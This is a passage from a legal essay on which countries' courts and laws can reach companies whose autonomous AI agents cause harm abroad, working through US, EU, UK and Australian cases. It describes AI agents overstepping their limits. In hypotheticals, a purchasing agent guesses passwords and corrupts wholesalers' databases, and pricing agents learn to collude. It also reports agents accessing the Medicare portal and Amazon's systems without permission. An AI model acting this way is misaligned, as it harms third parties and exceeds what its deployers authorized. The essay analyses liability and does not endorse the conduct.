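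One trial judge's decision binds no other court, but judges around the country adopted *Zippo* because it was easy to apply. The scale became less useful within a few years, as nearly every commercial site added accounts, shopping carts or customer chat and almost all of them fell in the middle. Interactivity also doesn't show whether a site is aimed at a particular state, since a highly interactive site may not be directed at Pennsylvania and a plain page of text can be a deliberate attack on one person in Pittsburgh.

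The Ninth Circuit had meanwhile settled on a vaguer test, which required "something more" than a site that people in the state could open. A man who registered Panavision's trademark as a web address and demanded $13,000 to give it up met this test, because he knew he was injuring a company based in California. The court ruled the other way on a British bed and breakfast that used the name of Pebble Beach, the Californian golf resort. The owner could have foreseen some effect in California, but the court required more than a foreseeable effect, which differs sharply from the foreseeability standard in the 1982 antitrust Act.

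The Ninth Circuit still treats interactivity as one factor among several. In *Briskin*, Judge Collins agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He wanted to drop the "something more" requirement as well, calling it "at best unhelpful and at worst misleading".

### *Walden v. Fiore* (2014)

The Supreme Court narrowed *Calder* in a case unrelated to the internet. A police officer at Atlanta's airport seized about $97,000 in cash from two gamblers on their way home to Nevada. They said he then wrote a false affidavit to help the government keep it. They sued him in Nevada, where he knew they lived and would feel the loss.

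The Court held unanimously that Nevada's courts could not hear the case. The officer had never gone to Nevada or sent anything or anyone there. The Court wrote that "the plaintiff cannot be the only link between the defendant and the forum," meaning the state where the court sits. The defendant's own conduct has to create the connection. The Court explained in the same way that the libel in *Calder* was connected to California itself, because Californians had read it and thought less of Jones.

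*Walden* binds every American court, but in a footnote the Supreme Court deliberately left open how "virtual" contacts count, giving phishing and fraudulent access to financial accounts as examples. Those examples are closer to what a misbehaving AI agent might do than anything else in the decision, and the Court has not returned to them.

### *Briskin v. Shopify* (2025)

In June 2019 Brandon Briskin, who lived in California, bought athletic wear on his iPhone from a Californian brand's website. The payment form carried the brand's name, but Shopify, a Canadian company that runs online stores for merchants, had generated it and received his details. Briskin alleged that Shopify also put tracking cookies on his phone, followed what he did across its network of merchants, and sold the resulting profile.

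Shopify replied that it did the same thing wherever a shopper was. Only 8 percent of its merchants were in California. The trial court and a three-judge panel agreed with Shopify, partly because earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had required "differential targeting", meaning that the defendant had to single out the state. In one of those decisions, the court held that a pornography site run from Poland could not be sued in the United States because its market was global.

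Eleven judges reheard the case, and in April 2025 ten of them let it go ahead. The majority overruled the differential targeting requirement because it let a company direct its business at all fifty states and escape the courts of nearly all of them. An interactive platform now "expressly aims" its conduct at a state if its contacts with the state are its "own choice" and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", even if it treats every state the same way. Shopify's contacts qualified because its software had detected that the phone was in California when it installed the cookies, and because Shopify allegedly made money from the data. The majority compared this conduct to entering a Californian's home by deceit and copying the files.

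Judge Callahan, the only dissenter, thought that the majority had ignored *Walden* and invented jurisdiction based on a "traveling cookie". In her view, if Briskin looked at a shirt online in California, drove around Lake Tahoe, and pressed "Pay now" in Nevada, both states could claim jurisdiction over Shopify only because of where he chose to drive. The majority answered that Shopify knew the phone was in California. That answer is not very satisfying, because Shopify's software would presumably have detected that the phone was in Nevada too. The majority's better answer was that if Shopify does the same thing to people in all fifty states, it isn't unfair for the courts of all fifty to hear cases about it.

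Thirty states and the District of Columbia had supported Briskin. Others strongly objected to the ruling, including Eric Goldman's blog, which titled its commentary *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (2025). *Briskin* binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers nine western states, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands (Stempel, *Shopify must face data privacy lawsuit in US*, 2025). State courts, including California's, and other federal appeals courts can disagree with it.

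The case has moved slowly. In July 2026, seven years after Briskin bought the athletic wear, the trial judge refused a second request to dismiss it, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify loses a second bid to dismiss a California class action* (2026).

### *Freeman v. 3Commas* (2026)

Shopify admitted that it could tell where Briskin's phone was. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered *Freeman v. 3Commas Technologies OÜ*, in which the defendant admitted much less. 3Commas is an Estonian company that sells software for trading cryptocurrency. Its customers sued in California over a data breach, and the trial court dismissed the case.

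Two of the three appeal judges reversed that decision. They reasoned that, under *Briskin*, it is enough that a company knows "either actually or constructively" about its customers in a state and profits from them. Constructive knowledge is what the company ought to have known. 3Commas could see users' internet addresses, which give a rough location, and charged value added tax according to where each customer was. Its privacy policy had a section on Californian privacy rights and mentioned no other jurisdiction's rules. Its contract with Cloudflare, a San Francisco company that helped keep its website running, provided for Californian law and courts in any dispute between them.

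Judge Miller dissented. Three plaintiffs said they lived in California, but none claimed to have given 3Commas a Californian billing address, or even to have visited the site without software that hides a user's location. Miller observed that most online businesses have a paragraph about Californian privacy rights, and one about European law, and that treating the Californian paragraph as proof of targeting would expose many companies to suit in California when they had no other link to the state. The plaintiffs had also not shown that their loss had anything to do with the Cloudflare contract.

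Miller is right about Cloudflare. If a contract with a Californian supplier counted for much, software companies all over the world could be sued in San Francisco. The tax evidence is harder to dismiss, because a company that charges tax by location has a reason to find out where its customers are. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Miller would have let the customers amend their complaint, which they had drafted before *Briskin*, to add facts showing that 3Commas knew its customers' locations.

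The court marked *Freeman* as unpublished, so it is a precedent only in narrow circumstances, such as later proceedings between the same parties. The law firm DLA Piper still warns foreign technology companies that, after *Freeman*, their contracts with American suppliers, their privacy policies and the location data they collect may help bring them before a Californian court.

Courts outside the Ninth Circuit have also been willing to hear cases against platforms with users everywhere. Vermont's attorney general is suing Meta over alleged harm to teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta argued that neither the company nor its app design had specific ties to Vermont, while the state pointed to the many Vermont teenagers who use the apps. Vermont's highest court sided with the state. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Meta's appeal in May 2026 (Shopifreaks, *Supreme Court lets Vermont's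 lawsuit against Meta over harm to teens proceed*, 2026), but that refusal sets no precedent.

In all three cases the people harmed had used the defendant's service, but the victim of an AI agent's break-in may never have dealt with the companies behind it. Suppose the agent in the dentist's case had broken into a wholesaler in Fresno instead of one in Brazil, and the wholesaler sued the Irish deployer in California. The wholesaler could not argue that the deployer was profiting from it as a customer. It would do better to rely on the comparison with someone who enters a Californian's home and the question about hacking that *Walden* left open.

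### *Fuld v. PLO* (2025)

The Fifth Amendment restricts the federal government in the same words about due process that the Fourteenth Amendment uses to restrict the states, and for years most federal courts assumed that both amendments imposed the same limits on jurisdiction.

Because of this assumption, a group of American families lost a $655.5 million judgment against the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority. They had sued over attacks in Israel that killed or injured Americans. In 2016 the Second Circuit threw the judgment out, reasoning that the attackers had struck indiscriminately, hitting Americans by chance, and had not aimed at the United States. Congress responded in 2019 with a statute that treats the two organisations as accepting the jurisdiction of American courts if they do certain things, such as paying the families of attackers who killed or injured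 Americans.

The Supreme Court upheld the statute in June 2025, holding that the Fifth Amendment does not limit federal courts in the same way that the Fourteenth limits state courts. The limits on state courts exist partly to stop one state from intruding on the others. That concern does not apply to the federal government, which deals with foreign countries on behalf of the whole nation. The Court declined to define what limits remain, finding it sufficient that the statute was narrow, concerned attacks on Americans, and reflected a foreign policy judgment by Congress and the president.

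For foreign companies, *Fuld* mainly changes what Congress can do. Congress could probably now pass a law letting federal courts hear claims against foreign companies whose AI agents damage computers in the United States, without proof that the company targeted the country. How far such a law could go is uncertain, since damaging a database is very different from terrorism. Without a new law, *Fuld* has a smaller effect. An existing procedural rule lets federal courts hear federal claims against foreign defendants who are beyond the reach of any state's courts. Judges applying this rule have usually required minimum contacts with the United States as a whole, and *Fuld* gives plaintiffs a good argument against that requirement.

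*Fuld* does not change the limits on claims under state law. The Fourteenth Amendment still governs cases like Briskin's, which rested mainly on California statutes, and most claims for careless damage to property are also state claims. *Fuld* also does not make American statutes apply abroad, which is a separate question subject to the presumption against extraterritoriality.

### Australia and the EU

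The High Court of Australia had faced the problem of the borderless web page much earlier and did not see it as a barrier to jurisdiction. In October 2000 the American publisher Dow Jones put an article from its magazine *Barron's* online. Joseph Gutnick, a businessman in Melbourne, considered it defamatory and sued in the state of Victoria, where the website had a few hundred of its roughly 550,000 subscribers. Dow Jones argued that it had published the article in New Jersey, where its servers were, and that otherwise publishers would have to consult the law of every country "from Afghanistan to Zimbabwe".

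In *Dow Jones v. Gutnick* (2002), the court ruled for Gutnick because defamation injures a reputation where someone reads the material, which in this case was Victoria. The court thought the fear of liability everywhere was unrealistic, since a person can sue only where they have a reputation to lose, and a publisher that writes about a named individual can usually tell where that is. Gutnick had also promised to claim only for the harm in Victoria.

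The decision binds Australian courts and comes closer to a pure effects test than any of the American cases that followed *Calder*. But its answer to the fear of unlimited liability depends on the publisher knowing whom the article is about, which works for journalism but less well for software that may approach firms its owner has never heard of.

The EU's Court of Justice set out its best-known targeting criteria in *Pammer and Hotel Alpenhof* (2010), two joined cases about holidays. In one, a man from Germany found an Austrian hotel online, booked rooms by email, and left without paying. The hotel sued him in Austria. He objected that EU rules require a business to sue a consumer in the consumer's own country if the business has directed its activities there.

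The Court held that a business directs its activities at a country through its website only if there are signs that it meant to deal with customers there. It is not enough that people in that country can open the site, or that the site lists an email address. Naming the country as one the business serves, or paying a search engine to reach people there, is strong evidence. Other signs include prices in a foreign currency, a language not normally used where the business is based, a telephone number with an international code, a web address that doesn't end in the business's own country code, and directions for travellers from abroad. National courts must weigh these signs together, and no single list is conclusive.

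For many civil wrongs, the Court is less demanding. In *Pinckney* (2013), it held that a French court could hear a copyright claim because people in France could order the infringing discs from a website, whether or not the seller had aimed at France. The French court could award damages only for the harm in France. This is a sensible compromise because a country with a weak connection to the case decides only a small part of it. However, a victim with losses in nine countries may have to sue in all nine or in the defendant's home courts.

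### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018, and the UK kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU. Article 3(2) extends the regulation to companies with no establishment in the EU if they handle the personal data of people there. The handling must be "related to" either offering those people goods or services, free or paid, or monitoring how they behave in the EU.

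The first activity works much like the *Pammer* criteria. Under the GDPR's preamble, an accessible website is not enough, but languages, currencies and references to European customers can be evidence of an intention to serve them. The wording of the second requires no such intention. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, noted this in its 2019 guidelines, but thought that the word "monitoring" implies that a company has some purpose for the data. A company that never thought about Europe can therefore come under European law because it tracks people who happen to be there.

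Nationality and residence don't determine whether Article 3(2) protects someone. It protects a Brazilian tourist in Lisbon but generally not a Portuguese citizen on holiday in Brazil.

### Clearview AI in the British courts

The hardest test of the monitoring rule so far involves Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition searches. Its software copies pictures of faces from public web pages and social media, converts each face into a set of measurements, and stores them. A police officer who uploads a photograph gets back similar faces, with links to where they appeared. Clearview claims to have collected more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

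In May 2022 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, fined Clearview £7.5 million for collecting pictures of UK residents without their knowledge and ordered it to delete their data. Clearview appealed, arguing that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction over it. Its clients were foreign police forces, security agencies and their contractors, and it had no customers in the UK.

The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the Commissioner, ruled in October 2023. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *A clearer view of material scope?* (2025), it accepted that the service could affect UK residents even though nobody in the UK used it, and that the company therefore fell within the law's territorial scope. But the GDPR also has a material scope, which is the kinds of activity it covers. The tribunal thought that work for foreign law enforcement fell outside it, so Clearview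 won. The Commissioner then took fourteen months to get permission to appeal, based on the dates in the ICO's *Information Commissioner seeks permission to appeal Clearview AI Inc ruling* (2023).

The Upper Tribunal reversed the result in October 2025, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). It held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and that a private company does not fall under it merely because its customers are foreign governments.

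The tribunal also interpreted the monitoring rule very broadly. It held that a company can monitor behaviour without any human watching, by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data for possible later use in profiling people. It also held that the words "related to" cover a company whose data handling is connected with someone else's monitoring, so Clearview could come under British law because of what an American detective did with its search results.

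Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, has said that the company cannot tell from a public photo whether someone is French. In California, what a company knows about people's location can decide whether a court may hear the case, but under the Upper Tribunal's reading of the GDPR, Clearview's ignorance did not help it. The ruling would be useful against an AI agent that profiles people in Britain, even if nobody told it to look there, but not against one that corrupts a wholesaler's database, because that agent isn't monitoring anyone.

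The ruling binds the First-tier Tribunal, and the Upper Tribunal sent the case back there to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. On 19 December 2025, before the First-tier Tribunal had decided, the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) sets out the three grounds of appeal in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, relying on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner. Clearview denies both that it monitors anyone's behaviour and that its work is "related to" monitoring by its clients. Its third ground is that, if only the clients do the relevant monitoring, services to foreign states should be exempt. Privacy International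 contends that this ground cannot save Clearview if the court finds that the company does the monitoring itself, because Clearview does not claim immunity for its own activities.

Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business, as Burt (2026) reported in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026. Four and a half years after the fine, no British tribunal has decided whether Clearview did anything wrong, and the Commissioner cannot collect the fine while the appeals continue.

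### The fines nobody has collected

EU regulators have won clearer legal victories but have not collected their fines. Those in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview a total of roughly €100 million, including €20 million in Greece and €30.5 million in the Netherlands. According to noyb, Clearview ignored these decisions and did not challenge them in court. The Greek newsroom Solomon found in *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) that Clearview had paid nothing by April 2025. In October 2025 noyb still described the fines as ignored, and no payment has been reported since.

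The regulators had trouble even delivering documents to Clearview. The Greek regulator sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the Greek consulate in New York, which was supposed to hand it to the company. A consular note from September 2024 records that "no representative showed up to receive it". The Italian regulator also tried its country's consulate and got no reply. Article 27 of the GDPR requires a foreign company in Clearview's position to appoint a representative in the EU, partly to avoid this problem, but Clearview never did.

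Clearview appears to have no offices or assets in Europe that could be seized. The Greek regulator told Solomon that it could not begin its normal collection process against a company with no economic activity in Europe. No treaty obliges the United States to collect the fines for the regulator. One Greek official admitted that the regulator had chosen the maximum penalty for its symbolic value and added, "We don't expect to get the payment."

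Some authorities have tried to pressure people they can reach. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they risk large penalties if they use Clearview, and has investigated whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some privacy violations a crime, so prosecutors could use procedures that work across the EU. If they take up the case, Clearview's executives could be arrested when they travel to Europe.

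## Does the test still work when no person chose the country?

The dentist's purchasing agent ended up in Brazil because a wholesaler there had the lowest price. Neither the dentist nor anyone at the American developer or the Irish deployer chose Brazil. That doesn't matter under Section 409 of the Restatement, which requires only conduct and a substantial effect. But the tests that courts apply to cartels and websites also depend on what the defendant intended, expected or targeted. An agent that chooses its own sites and tools while running affects some of these requirements much more than others.

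| Element | What it depends on | What is left when the agent picks the site |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (*Alcoa*, *Hartford Fire*) | What the company's managers meant to affect | They meant the agent to do its task, but had no country in mind |
| Foreseeability (the 1982 Act, the EU test) | What a sensible company would have expected | Harm somewhere is often foreseeable; harm in one particular country often isn't |
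| Directness (the 1982 Act; "immediate" in the EU test) | The chain of events between conduct and harm | Little changes if one company runs all the software in the chain |
| Substantiality (section 409, the 1982 Act, the EU test) | The size of the harm in the country | The requirement is the same, but an agent can spread harm thinly |
| Targeting (*Calder*, *Briskin*) | The defendant's own conduct toward the place | The answer depends on whether the agent's choice counts as the company's |

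Intent is the hardest part of the test to prove, because a company can't mean to affect a country it has never thought about. To address this kind of problem, *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for care, so that they can trace fault back to developers, deployers and users. In the wholesaler's case, the logs might show that the agent read a Brazilian address and then started trying passwords. That would be decent evidence that the agent directed its actions at a Brazilian business, but it would not show that any manager meant to affect Brazil. A court would still need a rule that counts the agent's plan as the company's.

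Foreseeability works better because it doesn't depend on what this particular company was thinking. The type of harm is becoming hard to call unforeseeable. Now that an OpenAI agent has broken into the Australian Medicare portal, a developer can't plausibly claim that it never imagined an agent guessing a password. The location is harder to foresee, because almost any powerful agent could foreseeably cause harm somewhere, but almost never in Brazil specifically. A sensible compromise is to ask whether the company should have expected the agent to act in a class of places that included Brazil. A deployer that sends an agent to find medical equipment at the best price anywhere should expect it to contact wholesalers in most countries that sell such equipment online. The wording of the American and EU tests allows this reading.

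Agents can also make the chain between conduct and harm very long. In an example from Mukherjee and Chang, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates sub-agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Several layers of software separate the user's harmless instruction from the copying. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that agents can create other agents with no registration and no record of the legal authority under which each one acts, so a victim may be unable to reconstruct the chain.

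The Ninth Circuit's strict definition of "direct" requires an immediate consequence, so a defendant would count each sub-agent as a separate step. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a chain of causation usually breaks when another person makes a free and unexpected choice, and the law does not regard a sub-agent as a person. Mukherjee and Chang describe AI's lack of legal status as a source of gaps in liability, but here it helps the victim, because the deployer has nobody else to blame. The deployer has a better argument if its agent passes part of the job to an agent that another company runs. In that situation, *Law at the Speed of AI* focuses on whether anyone authorised the delegation.

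American lawyers already disagreed about the targeting requirement before agents came along. *The Ninth Circuit Wrecked Internet Jurisdiction Law…And For What?* lists questions about *Briskin* that Goldman, its author, could not answer for a law school class, including whether aiming everywhere differs from aiming nowhere. An agent with no geographic limits fits either description. In the Ninth Circuit, a company that treats every state alike can still be aiming at each of them, but other federal appeals courts require a closer connection, according to the law firm Cahill's *US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit Once Again Weighs In* (2025).

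### Does autonomy matter?

One view is that autonomy changes nothing important, because harm has a location whatever caused it. The wholesaler's records are just as useless whether a burglar, a bug or an AI agent corrupted them, and the customers who can't get their orders are in Brazil in each case. Svantesson takes roughly this position in *AI and Private International Law*, summing up the effect of AI on targeting and similar rules as "New twists, but same old issues." Courts were already struggling to decide what connects an online event to a country, and states were already claiming broad jurisdiction while refusing to enforce each other's judgments. Svantesson accepts, though, that AI can make it harder to work out whom to sue.

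This view also holds that software is its operator's instrument. The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can act "without review or action by an individual", and Baker McKenzie, a law firm, takes this as a sign that legal responsibility doesn't stop with the software. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar argument from a paper by the law professor Daniel Gervais and the researcher John Nay, who call the AI "the means of attribution, not its target". They argue that courts already infer people's intentions from their conduct and attribute intentions to corporations, which have no minds, so courts could do the same with an AI system's conduct without treating the system as a person.

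Some law already follows this approach. As Lee and colleagues report, a California statute of October 2025, AB 316, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. In March 2026 a federal judge in California treated access to Amazon's systems by an agent from the AI company Perplexity as access by the company itself. The judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken computer intrusion laws and ordered it to stop using agents to access those systems. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the agent had entered Amazon's site after Amazon sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop.

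These examples make it hard for a company to disown its agent, but they establish who is responsible, not which country's law or courts can deal with the matter. Perplexity knew from Amazon's letter whose computers its agent was using. AB 316 leaves defendants free to argue about causation and foreseeability, and no state statute can relax the constitutional limits on that state's courts. Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, such as how persistently it pursued its goal and how well anyone can explain its behavior, but none concerns location. A court could accept all of this, hold that the deployer broke into the wholesaler's database, and still have to decide whether the deployer had aimed anything at Brazil.

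On the opposing view, autonomy makes a large difference because jurisdictional rules are supposed to give people notice. A company considering selling in Brazil can hire a Brazilian lawyer, buy insurance, or stay out, but a company whose agent picks a Brazilian site halfway through a task has no chance to do any of these. Its connection with Brazil also looks like the "random, isolated, or fortuitous" contacts that American courts disregard, since the agent might have broken into a wholesaler in Thailand instead if the one in Brazil had charged a little more.

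This objection is strong where countries' laws differ, as they do on what an agent may say about a politician or what personal data it may collect. It is much weaker for break-ins, because the deployer didn't need to know Brazilian law to know that guessing a stranger's password is wrong.

### Calls to an unknown place

American courts faced a version of this problem about twenty years ago, when callers could no longer tell where their calls would be answered. Citron (2006), in *Minimum Contacts in a Borderless World*, explains that courts had relied on area codes. A New Yorker who dialled a San Francisco number knew that the phone would ring in California, so a judge could treat the call as a deliberate contact with that state. Mobile phones weakened this assumption, and internet telephony removed it by letting subscribers choose any area code and answer anywhere.

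In one of Citron's examples, a caller in Michigan dials a New York number and reaches a company president in Philadelphia. If the call harms the company, the harm occurs in Pennsylvania, which the caller never knowingly contacted. The caller meant to contact New York, but nothing happened there. The company may therefore have to sue in Michigan.

Citron sees two ideas behind the American rules on jurisdiction. One is a state's power over what happens in its territory. The other is an implied bargain, in which someone who knowingly deals with a state accepts its courts in return for the protection of its laws. Courts reached the same result under either idea as long as callers knew where they were calling. With mobile phones, courts had to choose between the two, and several chose the bargain. A South Dakota court refused to hear a claim about a threatening call to a mobile phone with a South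 Dakota number, because the caller did not know where the owner was. The Supreme Court of Texas said in 2005 that phone calls were "obsolete as proof of purposeful availment", meaning that they no longer showed a deliberate connection with a state.

A New York case that Citron mentions is even closer to the problem of AI agents. A company's human agent was in New York when he spoke to the plaintiff on his mobile phone, but the court refused to hear the case against the company, calling his presence there a "mere fortuity." The Irish deployer will argue that this reasoning applies even more strongly to software that was on a server in São Paulo for four minutes.

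Citron thinks these courts took the wrong approach. When the parties can't know each other's location, Citron would have courts drop the requirement of a deliberate connection and consider the strength of the state's interest in what happened on its territory. The existing rules against unreasonably burdensome lawsuits would protect defendants. People who use such technology know that their messages may arrive anywhere, and in that sense have "assumed the risk".

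The phrase comes from *Verizon v. Ralsky* (2002), which is probably the most useful American precedent for the wholesaler. The defendants had sent millions of spam emails through Verizon's servers in Virginia. They argued that they had not known where the servers were, so Virginia's courts could not hear the case. The judge held that they could not escape jurisdiction by "simply pleading ignorance" of the location. A federal court in Mississippi reasoned similarly about a woman who had sent a damaging email to people around the world, including some in Mississippi, and held that she had acted "at her own peril". Neither court required the defendant to have had the particular state in mind, which supports the idea that foreseeing a class of places can be enough.

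This is hard to apply to agents for two reasons. First, the spammers meant to send every message and were ignorant only of the destination, whereas the deployer never wanted a break-in anywhere. Second, the Supreme Court has moved in the other direction since Citron wrote. In *Walden* it required that the defendant's own conduct create the connection with the state, although it left open how this applies to hacking. Berman (2025) notes that the Court has still not settled on a coherent framework for the internet economy, and would go further than Citron by having courts stop focusing on territorial contacts altogether.

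In one respect, the victim of an agent has a better argument than Citron's victims did. The person in Michigan could not find out where the phone was ringing, but an agent on a wholesaler's website usually has several ways to tell where the business is. The site gives a street address, a telephone number and prices in Brazilian reais. The deployer may know nothing about Brazil, but its logs probably show where the wholesaler is.

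### Software that reaches into a state

Car makers that update their vehicles remotely are in almost the opposite position to Citron's caller. Boyd, in *Over-the-Air in Personam*, uses Tesla in South Carolina as a test case. The state had about 6,400 registered Teslas in 2022, but Tesla had no dealerships or repair shops there. It maintained the cars mainly by sending them software updates over mobile networks or Wi-Fi. In December 2023, a single recall required it to update nearly 2 million cars across the United States. Boyd argues that these updates are deliberate contacts with South Carolina, so its courts should be able to hear claims from people injured by a bad update.

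Tesla would probably rely on *World-Wide Volkswagen* (1980). A family bought a car in New York and had an accident while driving through Oklahoma. The Supreme Court held that Oklahoma's courts could not hear claims against the New York dealer or its distributor, because only the buyers had taken the car to Oklahoma. The dealer could foresee that a car might travel, but that was not enough. Boyd answers that Tesla itself knows where the car is and contacts it after it arrives in the state. Boyd also relies on a 2021 case in which the Court let states hear claims over Ford cars first sold elsewhere. The Court did so partly because Ford had repair shops and advertised in those states, and Tesla's updates do much of what a repair shop does.

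Boyd's argument seems right for cars, and it would also work for claims by an agent's users. A deployer knows roughly where its customers are and changes the software they rely on. If the agent had emptied the dentist's bank account, a Portuguese court would therefore have a good reason to hear the case. The wholesaler's case differs because neither company sent it anything on purpose.

But the comparison exposes a weakness in the deployer's defense. *World-Wide Volkswagen* protects sellers from their customers' decisions about where to take a product. Here the agent went to Brazil by itself, without the dentist taking it there, from servers the deployer rented and under instructions the deployer wrote. It is hard to see why a rule about other people's choices should protect the company that was running the product at the time.

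The Ninth Circuit came close to this question in *Freeman*. 3Commas sells bots that trade automatically on at least 14 cryptocurrency platforms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Consumers Revive Data Breach Suit Over Millions in Crypto Losses* (2026), but the court did not discuss where the bots traded. A wholesaler could still argue that the court's reasoning about constructive knowledge extends from customers to the deployer's logs, because a company ought to know where its own software is working. The deployer would answer that *Freeman* concerned paying customers, and that nobody reads the logs of a hundred thousand purchasing tasks.

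### Could the company have kept the agent out?

A deployer can restrict its agent to sites in named countries, or require a person's approval before the agent deals with a new country. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests giving AI systems an up-to-date database of different countries' laws and instructions for working out which apply. A company that could have used such controls and didn't has arguably chosen to let its agent act anywhere. That choice matters under *Briskin*, where the question was whether the contacts were the company's "own choice".

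Courts have refused for decades to apply this reasoning to websites, which is the obvious objection to applying it to agents. An American court, for example, didn't treat a British bed and breakfast owner's failure to block website visitors from California as aiming at California. Citron's distinction between a website that people visit and a caller who reaches out to someone in another place answers the objection, because an agent that logs into a stranger's database is plainly more like the caller.

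Geographic controls are also unreliable. The wholesaler might use a .com address and keep its data in Chile, so an agent instructed to avoid Brazil could still damage a Brazilian business. A deployer that made a serious effort to keep its agent out should be able to argue that the contact was fortuitous. This would give companies a reason to install the controls. It would also answer another of Goldman's questions about *Briskin*, which was how Shopify could avoid jurisdiction in California.

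The argument from choice is convincing against deployers, because they decide what their agents can reach. It is less convincing against a developer that supplies a model to thousands of deployers and has no say in where they use it. Users vary in how much choice they have, and the dentist may not have had a setting for countries. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who sets up a business run by agents with no human oversight, and notes how difficult it would be to hold the founder liable for what they do. But this founder is also a deployer, and chose to leave the agents unrestricted.

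### Sixty countries

An example with invented figures shows how the tests work at scale. A hospital chain asks the Irish company's purchasing agent to find 10,000 X-ray sensors as cheaply as possible, anywhere in the world. The agent creates sub-agents to check stock at thousands of wholesalers. The sub-agents get past the login page and corrupt the order database of every wholesaler that uses a certain inventory program. This affects 2,400 firms in 60 countries. Each firm loses $25,000, for a total of $60 million.

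The inventory program is most popular in Mexico, where 1,020 firms lose $25.5 million, and in Japan, where 800 firms lose $20 million. Each of the other 58 countries, including Uruguay, has ten affected firms that together lose $250,000.

Now suppose that Mexico and Uruguay had both adopted the wording of the 1982 American antitrust Act, the EU's qualified effects test and the *Calder* test. (The first two are antitrust rules, so neither country could use them for damaged databases without a new law. Krisch (2022), in *Jurisdiction Unbound*, notes that the effects doctrine remains contested outside competition law.)

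The effect in Mexico would probably satisfy the American antitrust test. A loss of $25.5 million across a thousand firms is substantial, and it is direct if the court treats the sub-agents as part of one company's software. A company that sends an agent to search the whole world should expect it to deal with wholesalers in an economy as large as Mexico's. The effect in Uruguay would probably fail the test, because $250,000 is unlikely to be a substantial effect on a country's commerce.

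The EU test gives much the same result for Mexico. Uruguay would try to rely on *Intel*, in which the Court of Justice counted the Lenovo deals, despite their negligible effect in Europe, by adding them to other parts of Intel's conduct. The Court did not add harm elsewhere to harm in Europe, so even if Uruguay counts all the sub-agents' actions together, the loss in Uruguay is still $250,000.

A country's size therefore matters. If 25 of the lightly hit countries belong to the EU, the EU can treat their losses as a single effect of $6.25 million within its territory, although no member state could show more than $250,000 alone.

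The *Calder* test is the hardest to satisfy, even for Mexico. The deployer intentionally ran the agent but didn't expressly aim it at Mexico or know that Mexicans would be harmed. Under *Briskin*, the Mexican firms could argue that contacts with 1,020 businesses are not isolated or fortuitous. They could find some support in *John Doe 1; John Doe 2 v. Fenix International Limited* (2026), where the Ninth Circuit held that more than 10,000 subscriptions in California were enough to show that Fenix, the company behind OnlyFans, had aimed its conduct at the state. But Fenix was earning $400 million a year from Californians, while the deployer earned nothing from the Mexican wholesalers, so their claim could fail despite the size of the loss. Uruguay's ten firms would have almost no chance unless the court accepted that leaving the agent unrestricted was a choice to act everywhere.

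If courts apply the tests strictly, 58 countries that have lost $14.5 million between them cannot base jurisdiction on effects. If the same total loss were spread evenly, at $1 million in each of the 60 countries, a strict court might not find a substantial effect anywhere. Svantesson warns of such gaps, in which no country's law or courts can deal with an event. The gap in this example would not be complete, because Ireland could still regulate the deployer as an Irish company, though it would be acting for victims who are nearly all abroad.

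The countries could avoid the problem by relying on territory instead, since the sub-agents entered computers in most of them. But then up to 60 countries would have a claim against one company over one task, and Uruguay's would be as valid as Mexico's. A lenient reading of "substantial" would have the same result. Svantesson uses "hyper regulation" to describe a situation where so many laws apply that a company can't realistically comply with all of them, yet some country may well enforce them. Krisch finds that business regulation has already developed in this direction. Many states have valid claims based on weak connections, no rule ranks the claims, and in practice a few large economies decide what companies must do.

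The gap seems worse than the overlap when the harm is damage to computers. Countries' rules against breaking into databases are similar enough that a company can obey all of them by keeping its agent from breaking in. Courts could close the gap by considering the whole event when they judge whether the harm is substantial, but awarding damages only for losses in their own country. The EU's Court of Justice already limits damages this way for online copyright claims. Uruguay's courts could then award damages for the $250,000 lost there without claiming to regulate the other $59.75 million in losses.

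### Pricing agents that learn to collude

Price-fixing raises a different problem, because companies generally know which countries they sell to. In simulations, economists have found that pricing programs can learn to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude and without exchanging messages. Each program learns to keep its price high because a cut leads the other to cut too, and both then earn less.

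Suppose a Korean and a Turkish manufacturer each use an agent to set the price of a solvent, and the agents learn to collude. Buyers in the United States then pay 8 percent more. Both manufacturers chose to sell there, so targeting is easy to show, even though neither chose to collude.

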